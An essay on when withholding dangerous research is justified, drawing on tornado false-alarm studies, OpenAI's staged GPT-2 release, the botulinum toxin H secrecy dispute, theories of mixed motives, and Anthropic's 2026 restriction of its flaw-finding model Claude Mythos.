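Weather forecasters issue many warnings and can usually find out which ones were wrong. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

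Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They inferred that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

Casualty counts are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. They estimated that a county false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

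Yet the same people hardly seemed to notice false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. A county's actual ratio didn't predict what its residents thought it was. It is hard to see how people would come to distrust warnings because of false alarms that they don't notice, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result. They note that much of the earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no effect.

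Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect either. They surveyed a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys. On average, respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39%, when it was over 85%. The actual ratio didn't predict whether they reported taking protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report it. After a false alarm, people said they felt relief and gratitude much more than anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though people may not predict their own behaviour well. In Carnation, a town where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

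An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of cold nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting unnecessarily wasted $1,000, and missing a freeze cost $4,000 more than salting would have, so by the formula above the right threshold for salting was a 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%, chance of a freeze. A computer advised different groups to salt at different thresholds. LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of which had a freeze.

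| Computer advised salting above | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. But students trusted forecasts with a 40% threshold, which missed 11 of the 18 freezes, as much as those with a 30% threshold. A source that tries to maximise trust may therefore give worse advice than one that accepts some false alarms. In this game, warning too rarely cost $15,000 more than the best policy, compared with $1,000 more for warning too readily.

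False alarms had a modest effect. Among students who received only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better. With the 20% threshold, it made them follow the advice more often and reduced the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991.

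False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence is too mixed to support a large K. Tornadoes are an imperfect guide to AI. People in the southeastern United States hear many tornado warnings and soon see whether a tornado arrives, whereas an AI company may announce only a few dangerous results, and nobody may learn whether it was right. A single famous mistake could therefore matter more in AI. The experiment with probabilities suggests that stating the odds is a simple precaution. If Haven says there is a one-in-five chance that its method is dangerous, people have less reason to feel misled when it turns out to be harmless.

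### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

OpenAI gave no such probability in its best-known warning. On 14 February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could often continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the full dataset, but it published a paper and a version of the model about 8% of the full size.

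Some critics said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. According to VentureBeat, they included François Chollet, who created the widely used AI software Keras. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, discussed these charges and made a case for release, though he didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Without the model, other researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold it but criticised how the company did so, warning of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

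The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI against critics who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people had long used to make fake pictures without destroying public trust. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, and withheld the full model, with about 1.5 billion, until 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that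 misuse of the latest version or a discovery by a research partner could change that plan.

The partners found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's writing, but warned that it wasn't reliable enough to use alone.

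These findings concerned what people could do with GPT-2. When OpenAI looked for actual misuse, it found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could replicate such models. The Verge (2019) noted that others had already replicated the work. Although other developers had also released larger models since August, OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release (OpenAI's *GPT-2*, 2019).

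### A false alarm or a rehearsal?

The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, since OpenAI was still withholding the full model. The period after its release is more informative, because anyone could then download the model. No wave of fake news followed that people could trace to it. As a warning about GPT-2 itself, OpenAI's announcement looks mostly like a false alarm.

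The 2019 warning looks better as a prediction of where the technology was heading. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence operations had used its much stronger models to write posts and articles, though this had apparently gained them little audience. People who worried about machine-written propaganda in 2019 were right that propagandists would want it, but they may have overestimated how much it would help them.

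OpenAI's defenders can also say that the company used GPT-2 to try out a way to release dangerous models before it had one that was clearly dangerous. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI wanted to create historical examples that others could learn from. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the fanfare was necessary.

A rehearsal can be worthwhile even if the danger isn't real. Suppose the practice is worth R in either case. The threshold is then (F + K − R) / (F + K + L). If R is 15 and the other numbers are as before, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 15/120, or about 0.13. This makes OpenAI's decision easier to justify, especially since the delay lasted only nine months and the smaller versions were available for most of that time.

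But people who run a fire drill normally say that it is a drill, which keeps K low. OpenAI was only partly clear about this. In February it called its decision an experiment, which counts against the suspicion that it invented the rehearsal later to excuse a mistake. But it gave the danger of misuse as its reason, and did not adopt the staged release until May. Journalists and their readers mostly heard that OpenAI had built a model too dangerous to release. If OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was probably safe and that it wanted to practise, it could have kept most of R and avoided most of K.

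Anyone who wants to dismiss a later warning, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos in 2026, can now compare it to GPT-2. The comparison has some basis. Clark and Dario Amodei both worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, so a critic can argue that some of the same people are raising the alarm again. If listeners regard Anthropic as the same source, and GPT-2 as its only previous alarm, their belief in the next alarm should fall from 0.56 to 0.36. If they think there is only an even chance that OpenAI's record in 2019 is relevant to Anthropic in 2026, their belief should fall to about 0.46.

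Either figure is only a starting point, and evidence about the new model can soon outweigh it. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting how people would use GPT-2's convincing text, which nobody could test in advance. A claim that a model can break into computers is easier to test, because experts can check whether the flaws it finds are real. A critic who cites GPT-2 but ignores such tests is relying on a company's reputation when better evidence is available.

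### Botulinum toxin H

The public learned more about the danger of GPT-2 as OpenAI released larger versions, but in a case from biology, the way researchers withheld their discovery made it harder to check whether they were right about the danger.

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. Governments worry about its use as a weapon. Until 2013 scientists recognised seven types, A to G, and doctors had antitoxins for all of them. Then Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be an eighth in a sample from a sick baby. The bacteria made type B and an unfamiliar toxin that the team called type H. The existing antitoxins failed to protect mice given both toxins.

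The team that found a new botulinum toxin published two papers on it in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013 but left out its genetic sequence, fearing that someone could use it to make the toxin. The journal planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre. The journal's deputy editor saw no harm in withholding the sequence apart from the delay in releasing it.

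A scientist who reviewed one of the papers for the journal had agreed that it was too risky to release the sequence at once, but suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything instead. Ron Fouchier, who had led some of the disputed work on H5N1 bird flu, also wondered why the team hadn't waited for an antitoxin. "Why rush now?" he asked, according to Branswell in *Scientific American*. The editors felt that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. That was a reasonable aim, but without the sequence, most experts couldn't check the danger the papers described.

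The decision also appeared to have official backing that it lacked. The journal said a government committee had approved the papers, and the California department told reporters it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, a claim it later admitted was wrong. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote for the US Department of Health and Human Services that the government had neither approved the papers nor recommended withholding the sequence.

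### How secrecy delayed the test

According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first requested the bacterial strain itself in 2011, to test whether the country's stockpiled antitoxin worked. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked Arnon for it again. That September, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon to say he was close to giving up, even though the country's defences might have a serious gap against the toxin. The CDC finally received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers appeared.

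Other scientists had no more success. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for the sequence and said Arnon had told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, implying that Iranian scientists might use the sequence to make a weapon. Rummel doubted that anyone could make a weapon from the sequence alone, and he thought even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained in a letter to the journal that nobody could evaluate the discovery without the materials.

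The answer came quickly once the CDC had the strain. In December 2014, NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the existing antitoxin protected mice. The toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid. The part that does the damage resembles type F, but the part that antibodies mainly recognise resembles type A, so antibodies against type A work on it. The Food and Drug Administration, whose scientists knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence the same month.

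The CDC reached its reassuring answer about eleven months after receiving the strain. If it had received the strain at the end of 2011 and worked as fast, it would have had the answer in late 2012, almost a year before the alarming papers came out. There might then have been no public alarm.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that restricting access to the toxin and its sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Under the journal's condition, the sequence would stay secret until someone had an antitoxin, but the restrictions left few people able to find out whether they already had one.

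Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to be worse than overestimating it. The warning threshold reflects the same idea when L is much larger than F. They add that information clarifying the danger is then very valuable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that no antitoxin works, with F, K and L at 10, 20 and 90. Warning people and saying nothing each lose 22.5 on average (0.75 × 30 and 0.25 × 90). A quick and reliable test would avoid either loss, so it is worth up to 22.5. A laboratory therefore has the most to gain from letting someone else test its result when warning and silence look about equally bad.

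### How well does the antitoxin work?

Type H was not a complete false alarm. In June 2015 the CDC and the University of Wisconsin published a full study showing that a combination of antitoxins against types A and B completely blocked the strain's toxins. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that Arnon's team had got a different result because it used an older and weaker military antitoxin. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues then separated the new toxin from type B and confirmed that existing antitoxins neutralised it (*Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, 2016). The new toxin was less potent in mice than ordinary type A, though surprisingly active in cultured nerve cells.

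But the antitoxins work much less efficiently on the new toxin than on familiar types. Azarnia Tehran and Pirazzini (2018), in *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, put the difference at 20-fold to more than 500-fold, depending on the antitoxin. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, argued that this could matter for patients. They cite calculations that one vial of the stockpiled antitoxin could neutralise 50 to 54 mouse lethal doses per millilitre of a patient's blood serum. A mouse lethal dose is the amount that would kill half the mice that received it. Patients in one study of food poisoning had up to 32 doses per millilitre, but the highest level ever reported in such a case was 1,800, for type A. A patient with that much of the new toxin would need far more than one vial.

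Both sides had a stake in the answer. Arnon was one of Fan's co-authors, and Johnson worked on the studies that contradicted Arnon, who had refused Johnson's request for the strain. According to a review by Azarnia Tehran and Pirazzini, who belonged to neither group, Arnon's team was wrong that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise the toxin, but right that it was unusual and harder to treat. Scientists still disagree about whether to call it H, FA or HA.

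### Keim's custodian and sunset clause

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, wrote a commentary published with the 2015 study. As CIDRAP reported, he praised Arnon's team for recognising the danger and the journal for warning people without revealing the sequence. But he thought other laboratories could have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication. He also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone, and wrote that when public health is at risk, scientists shouldn't obstruct their competitors out of "personal, professional or commercial motives".

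It is hard to say whether Arnon had such motives. He kept the strain and the sequence from rival researchers, and while he did, nobody could challenge his discovery. But he also deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives in case of hackers, which suggests he really was afraid of misuse. A colleague at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who described himself as a friend, had wanted the strain too but respected Arnon's conviction. The department said it had little experience with such discoveries and had chosen to proceed carefully.

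Keim's proposals would help whatever Arnon's motives were. Laboratories could share dangerous data confidentially under binding agreements, much as hospitals and banks share sensitive information. To prevent researchers from using secrecy against their competitors, Keim suggested either giving the data to a third party with no conflict of interest or adding a sunset clause that requires the data to be released eventually.

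Even a one-year sunset clause starting at publication would have released the sequence in October 2014, only two months before the Food and Drug Administration did. A neutral custodian would have been more useful, because it could have sent the strain to the CDC in 2011. It would have needed to hold the bacteria as well as the data, since federal officials wanted a live strain for their tests. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to give independent testers access to the model itself, because a written description of its abilities wouldn't show whether existing defences work.

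A sunset clause is a better safeguard against information staying secret because nobody gets round to releasing it. But if no antitoxin had worked, a fixed date might have forced the release of a recipe for an untreatable poison. Any reviewers who can extend the deadline should therefore see test results as well as the original warning.

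## Can a decision with mixed motives be justified?

Arnon may have kept the botulinum sequence from other scientists both because he feared misuse and because some of them were his rivals. Haven and Summit each had a single motive, but most real decisions to withhold research probably have mixed motives, with public interest and self-interest supporting the same choice. Suppose a third laboratory, Vale, discovers the same method for breaking into computers and also keeps it secret for a year, because its directors want both to protect the public and to keep their lead.

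If Scanlon is right about motives, Vale is permitted to keep the method secret whenever Haven is. But people also want to know how much credit Vale's directors deserve. And outsiders who can't examine the method have to decide how much to trust a warning from a company that profits from it. Kant's readers, writers on humanitarian war and the US Supreme Court have all dealt with versions of these problems.

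### Credit for an act with two motives

Pomona College's *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023) discusses Kant's example of a shopkeeper who treats customers fairly because a reputation for cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denies that his act has moral worth. Kant also seems to hold that an act has moral worth only if duty was the sole motive. Vale's directors would then deserve no credit, however much they cared about the public. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, points out that someone would also deserve no credit for helping a friend move house if she did it both because she had promised to and because she enjoys helping.

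In 1979 the philosopher Richard Henson suggested that Kant might have had two kinds of credit in mind. The first is like a citation for bravery in battle, and a person earns it by doing her duty with no help from her other desires. The second is like a soldier's good fitness report, and she earns it if her sense of duty was strong enough to produce the act by itself, even if other motives also favoured it. Vale can't earn the first kind, because secrecy suited it commercially, but it might earn the second.

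Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that this makes credit too easy to earn. Suppose Vale's concern for the public favours secrecy with a strength of 6, its wish to keep its lead adds 4, and its scientists' wish for recognition favours publishing with a strength of 5. Without the commercial motive, Vale would still choose secrecy, by 6 to 5. But if publishing would attract investors, the commercial motive might favour publishing instead, and Vale would then publish, by 9 to 6. Vale's concern for the public was strong enough only because commercial pressure didn't oppose it, so Vale did the right thing partly by luck.

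Herman herself thinks duty must be the primary motive, the one that determines what the person does. Other motives can be present as long as duty sets limits on them. Pomona College's notes compare this to thrift, which doesn't make you want a new car but rules out an expensive one when a cheaper one would do. On this view, Vale's directors can welcome their lead, provided they would give it up if keeping the method secret were wrong.

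Fearnley would give someone with mixed motives credit for a good deed only if they would still do it for the right reason in a range of fairly normal situations, and more credit the wider the range. Fearnley imagines a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career. Suppose a newspaper drops its flattering story about her and decides to call her a hypocrite, because her welfare reforms increased the need for food banks. If she would then stay at home, her good deed depended on good publicity. But a woman who runs a marathon for charity loses no credit just because she would have dropped out with a broken ankle.

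Fearnley also discusses a gentler test, suggested by Benjamin Ferguson, in which we imagine the self-interested motive absent instead of opposed. She defends the harder test by arguing that the politician treats her career as a reason for acting, so it is fair to ask what she would do if it were a reason against. With the numbers above, Vale passes the gentler test and fails the harder one. The harder test is realistic for companies, since safety often costs them money.

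### Self-interested rescuers

The decision by Vale's directors could be permissible even if they deserve little credit for it. The debate about humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities in another country, is more directly about what is permissible. States seldom go to war without expecting to gain something. In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia and stopped its mass killings, but Jeangène Vilmer, in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, describes this as a side effect of self-defence.

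The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón applies the distinction between intention and motive to states. He thinks a justified intervention requires an intention to free the victims but not a good further motive, so a state could be justified in freeing them to gain an ally. Vale would pass a similar test because it intends to protect people. Summit's case is less clear because it intends to keep the method out of other people's hands, and protecting the public is only a side effect, as ending the massacres was for Vietnam.

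In *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* (2004), Alex Bellamy uses the just war tradition to argue that an intervener's intentions are vital to whether an intervention is legitimate. Frowe (2014) disagrees in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention*. She thinks an intervention is permissible if it has a sound justification and people can reasonably expect it to help. Roughly, there must be serious and widespread violations of rights that only military force can prevent, and the force must be proportionate. She argues that insisting on good intentions puts the intervener's moral character ahead of the interests of the people who need rescuing. She leaves open that intentions sometimes matter, but holds that imperfect ones don't make it impermissible to prevent great suffering.

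Frowe's argument seems right, and it applies to Vale for the same reason that Thomson's dying patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor. But self-interest can be evidence about whether an intervention will help. In Jeangène Vilmer's example, an army that secures the oil wells before it secures the population gives people reason to doubt that its intervention will help.

Jeangène Vilmer also explains why asking which motive came first is no use. Outsiders can't measure a state's motives when it has to decide, so a rule that the humanitarian motive must be dominant relies on the state's good faith. He would accept any self-interested motive that doesn't conflict with the victims' interests. For a laboratory, the cases to examine are therefore those where profit and safety conflict. If Vale refuses to warn a software maker because the two compete, its self-interest is no longer harmless.

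Frowe's sound justification is harder to establish for keeping a model secret than for intervening in a war. Journalists and refugees can often confirm, independently of the intervening state, that a massacre is taking place, but the main evidence that a secret model is dangerous often comes from the company keeping it secret.

### The same-decision test

American courts can deal with mixed motives without ranking them. FIRE's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* summarises the leading case, which the Supreme Court decided in 1977. Doyle, a teacher without tenure, had been in an altercation with a colleague, argued with cafeteria staff, sworn at students and made obscene gestures to girls. He then told a radio station about a memorandum on teachers' dress. The school board decided not to rehire him. The Constitution protected his call to the radio station, but the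 board could lawfully refuse to rehire him for the other incidents.

Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous court. Doyle had shown that the call was protected and had been a motivating factor in the board's decision. But the board could still win if it showed by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have made the same decision without the call. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, this is now known as the same-decision defence. Without it, a school might have to keep a teacher it had good reason to let go, just because he had also spoken to a journalist.

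The court made the board prove its own claim, which is sensible because the board had the records. A company that withholds research is in the same position, because it knows what its managers discussed and critics usually don't. However, wanting to make money isn't unlawful, unlike punishing protected speech. A company that fails the test has shown only that its decision depended on self-interest, and the decision may still have been right.

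### Five questions for a withholder

These debates suggest five questions to ask about a decision to withhold research:

- Would the withholder have made the same decision without the self-interested motive?
- Is the restriction no wider than the danger?
- Does the withholder bear a cost?
- Has it admitted all its motives?
- Does the restriction end when the danger does?

The same-decision test is the most direct way to find out whether safety was a sufficient reason. The best evidence is a record from before the decision, or the company's treatment of equally dangerous results with no commercial value. But a company that fails the test wasn't necessarily using safety as a pretext. If Vale's concern for the public had a strength of 4 instead of 6, neither that concern nor its desire to keep its lead, also at 4, would have been enough alone, but together they would have led it to withhold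 the method. A company can also pass the test while being sincerely wrong about the danger.

Outsiders can often judge how broad a restriction is without knowing anyone's motives. If only one step of a method is dangerous and a laboratory withholds the whole paper, it probably has another reason or hasn't tried to separate the dangerous step, though sometimes that step can't be separated. A narrow restriction can be self-interested too, since the most dangerous part of a result may also be the most valuable.

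Withholding a dangerous result at a financial loss is evidence that a laboratory is sincere. Suppose outsiders think a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or opportunistic. A careful laboratory withholds dangerous results 90% of the time, whether or not secrecy is profitable. An opportunistic one withholds them 90% of the time when secrecy is profitable and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the laboratory withholds a result when secrecy is profitable, outsiders learn nothing about its motives, and the chance that it is careful stays at 50%. If it withholds one at a loss, the chance rises to 90%. But an apparent sacrifice may be an investment in the company's reputation. A laboratory also shouldn't have to harm itself to prove that it means well, because the safest choice is sometimes the cheapest.

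A company that admits a self-interested motive lets people take that motive into account when they assess its warning, but the admission doesn't tell them how much the motive mattered. Jeangène Vilmer imagines someone who offers to help you, admits a personal interest in doing so, and insists that helping you is the main reason. You learn that the person is candid about one thing, but you still have to decide whether to believe the rest.

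An end date set in advance, like Keim's sunset clause, makes it harder for a company to keep a secret for commercial reasons once the danger has passed. But a company can also end a restriction out of self-interest. It may release a model because a competitor has caught up, but say the model has become safe.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used for training, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, so it is doubtful that OpenAI would have withheld so much for safety alone. The restriction was broad, had no end date and probably did the company little harm, though OpenAI did plan to share more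 with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. OpenAI was unusually candid about its motives, but it made a weak case that safety required so much secrecy.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

The questions are harder to answer when the danger is well supported and the company may also profit from announcing it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could let attackers remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another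 was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar abilities and that some might not be careful.

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model so they could find and fix flaws. They were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic hoped to offer models like Mythos to everyone eventually, but said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs.

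Critics, including the AI researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Gary Marcus, questioned this account and collectively raised publicity, investment and scarce computing capacity as other possible reasons for the restriction.

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power, as critics had said of GPT-2. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The same publicity could attract investors. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value had reached about $2 trillion by the time it sold shares to the public in November. That value shows how much the company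 had to gain from a good reputation, but not what its managers were thinking in April. And if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, it would have had to limit access anyway, and citing safety made it look better than admitting a shortage would have.

Defenders could accept that Anthropic benefited from the publicity. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but that he expected the caution was warranted. He checked the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the core of the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written reports of flaws had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real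 findings. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous best model had produced two.

A shortage of computing capacity also explains only part of what Anthropic did. It could explain the limited access, but a company that wanted to profit from scarce capacity would normally sell it to the highest bidder instead of giving $100 million of it away. Critics can reply that many of the recipients were potential customers, and both points could be true. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* described the restriction as, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but expressed reservations about how little the public was told.

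### What Anthropic and its critics learned later

In April, outsiders had little to check beyond a few repaired flaws and the digital fingerprints of others. More evidence came on 22 May in Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. That result counts against Schneier's claim that Mythos was no better than other models, at least for attacks of that kind.

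Repairs were slower. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said this was because many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, it had probably missed some patches, and its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

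On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project. It said that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with added safeguards against risky requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic said that it had tested the safeguards internally and with outside attackers, and that they would block some legitimate work at first.

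The US government later issued an export-control directive suspending all access to both models. The directive alone doesn't show that the safeguards had failed. By October Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

In November, critics focused on how few of the flaws had been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows more fixes.

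| Flaws in open-source software, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger, by Garrity's count | 217 |

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figures differ because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity counts only those that the ledger marks as fixed. Maintainers have patched about one in eight reported flaws by Anthropic's count and about one in 23 by Garrity's. Neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, so outsiders cannot calculate the total number of flaws Glasswing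 has fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in the dispute too.

In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It also sent many reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had said before the April launch that many AI-assisted reports were really good. In November he examined 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as low in severity.

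The slow repairs make the April restriction look more necessary but less effective. If Anthropic had released Mythos without safeguards, attackers could have found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. But Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start, and much of the open-source world hasn't been able to use that time.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Garrity treats this as evidence against the company's warnings. The evidence is weak, because we would also expect few attacks if defenders had found the flaws first.

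### Putting the questions to Anthropic

Restricting Mythos seems justified given what Anthropic knew in April, even if its managers also welcomed the publicity. The model could produce working attacks, many flaws had no fix, and the company didn't yet have safeguards it trusted. A careful company with nothing to gain from publicity would probably have restricted the model too.

That doesn't prove Anthropic itself would have done so. Anthropic also had a selfish reason not to withhold its best model, since it was giving up sales of access to it. OpenAI later limited its own most capable cybersecurity models to vetted users. This suggests that the danger was real, but OpenAI may also want to look both powerful and responsible. Anthropic's records could settle the question if it let an independent reviewer read what its managers wrote before 7 April about safety, publicity and computing capacity.

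Anthropic was worried mainly about cyberattacks, yet it also kept the model from people who wanted help with chemistry or ordinary programming. In April it said it couldn't yet separate the dangerous uses from the others. It did so in June with Fable, which gave the public most of the model's other abilities. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had said that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. It may have meant safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model for cyberdefence, which Fable largely prevented. But a critic could reasonably suspect that commercial pressure had lowered the standard.

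Anthropic lost some money, though outsiders can't tell how much. It gave up about two months of general sales. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that amount, since companies normally charge more for a model than they spend running it, and some recipients would later pay. The $4 million in donations was a real expense, but small for such a company.

Anthropic was less open about its motives than OpenAI had been with GPT-4. In its April announcement, Anthropic gave the prices and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, disclosing a political aim as well as a safety one. But it didn't discuss what it stood to gain from the publicity, or whether computing capacity affected the decision. Silence about a motive doesn't prove that the company had it, but a sentence on each would have helped readers judge the warning, especially after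 Anthropic lost trust over Fable's undisclosed limits.

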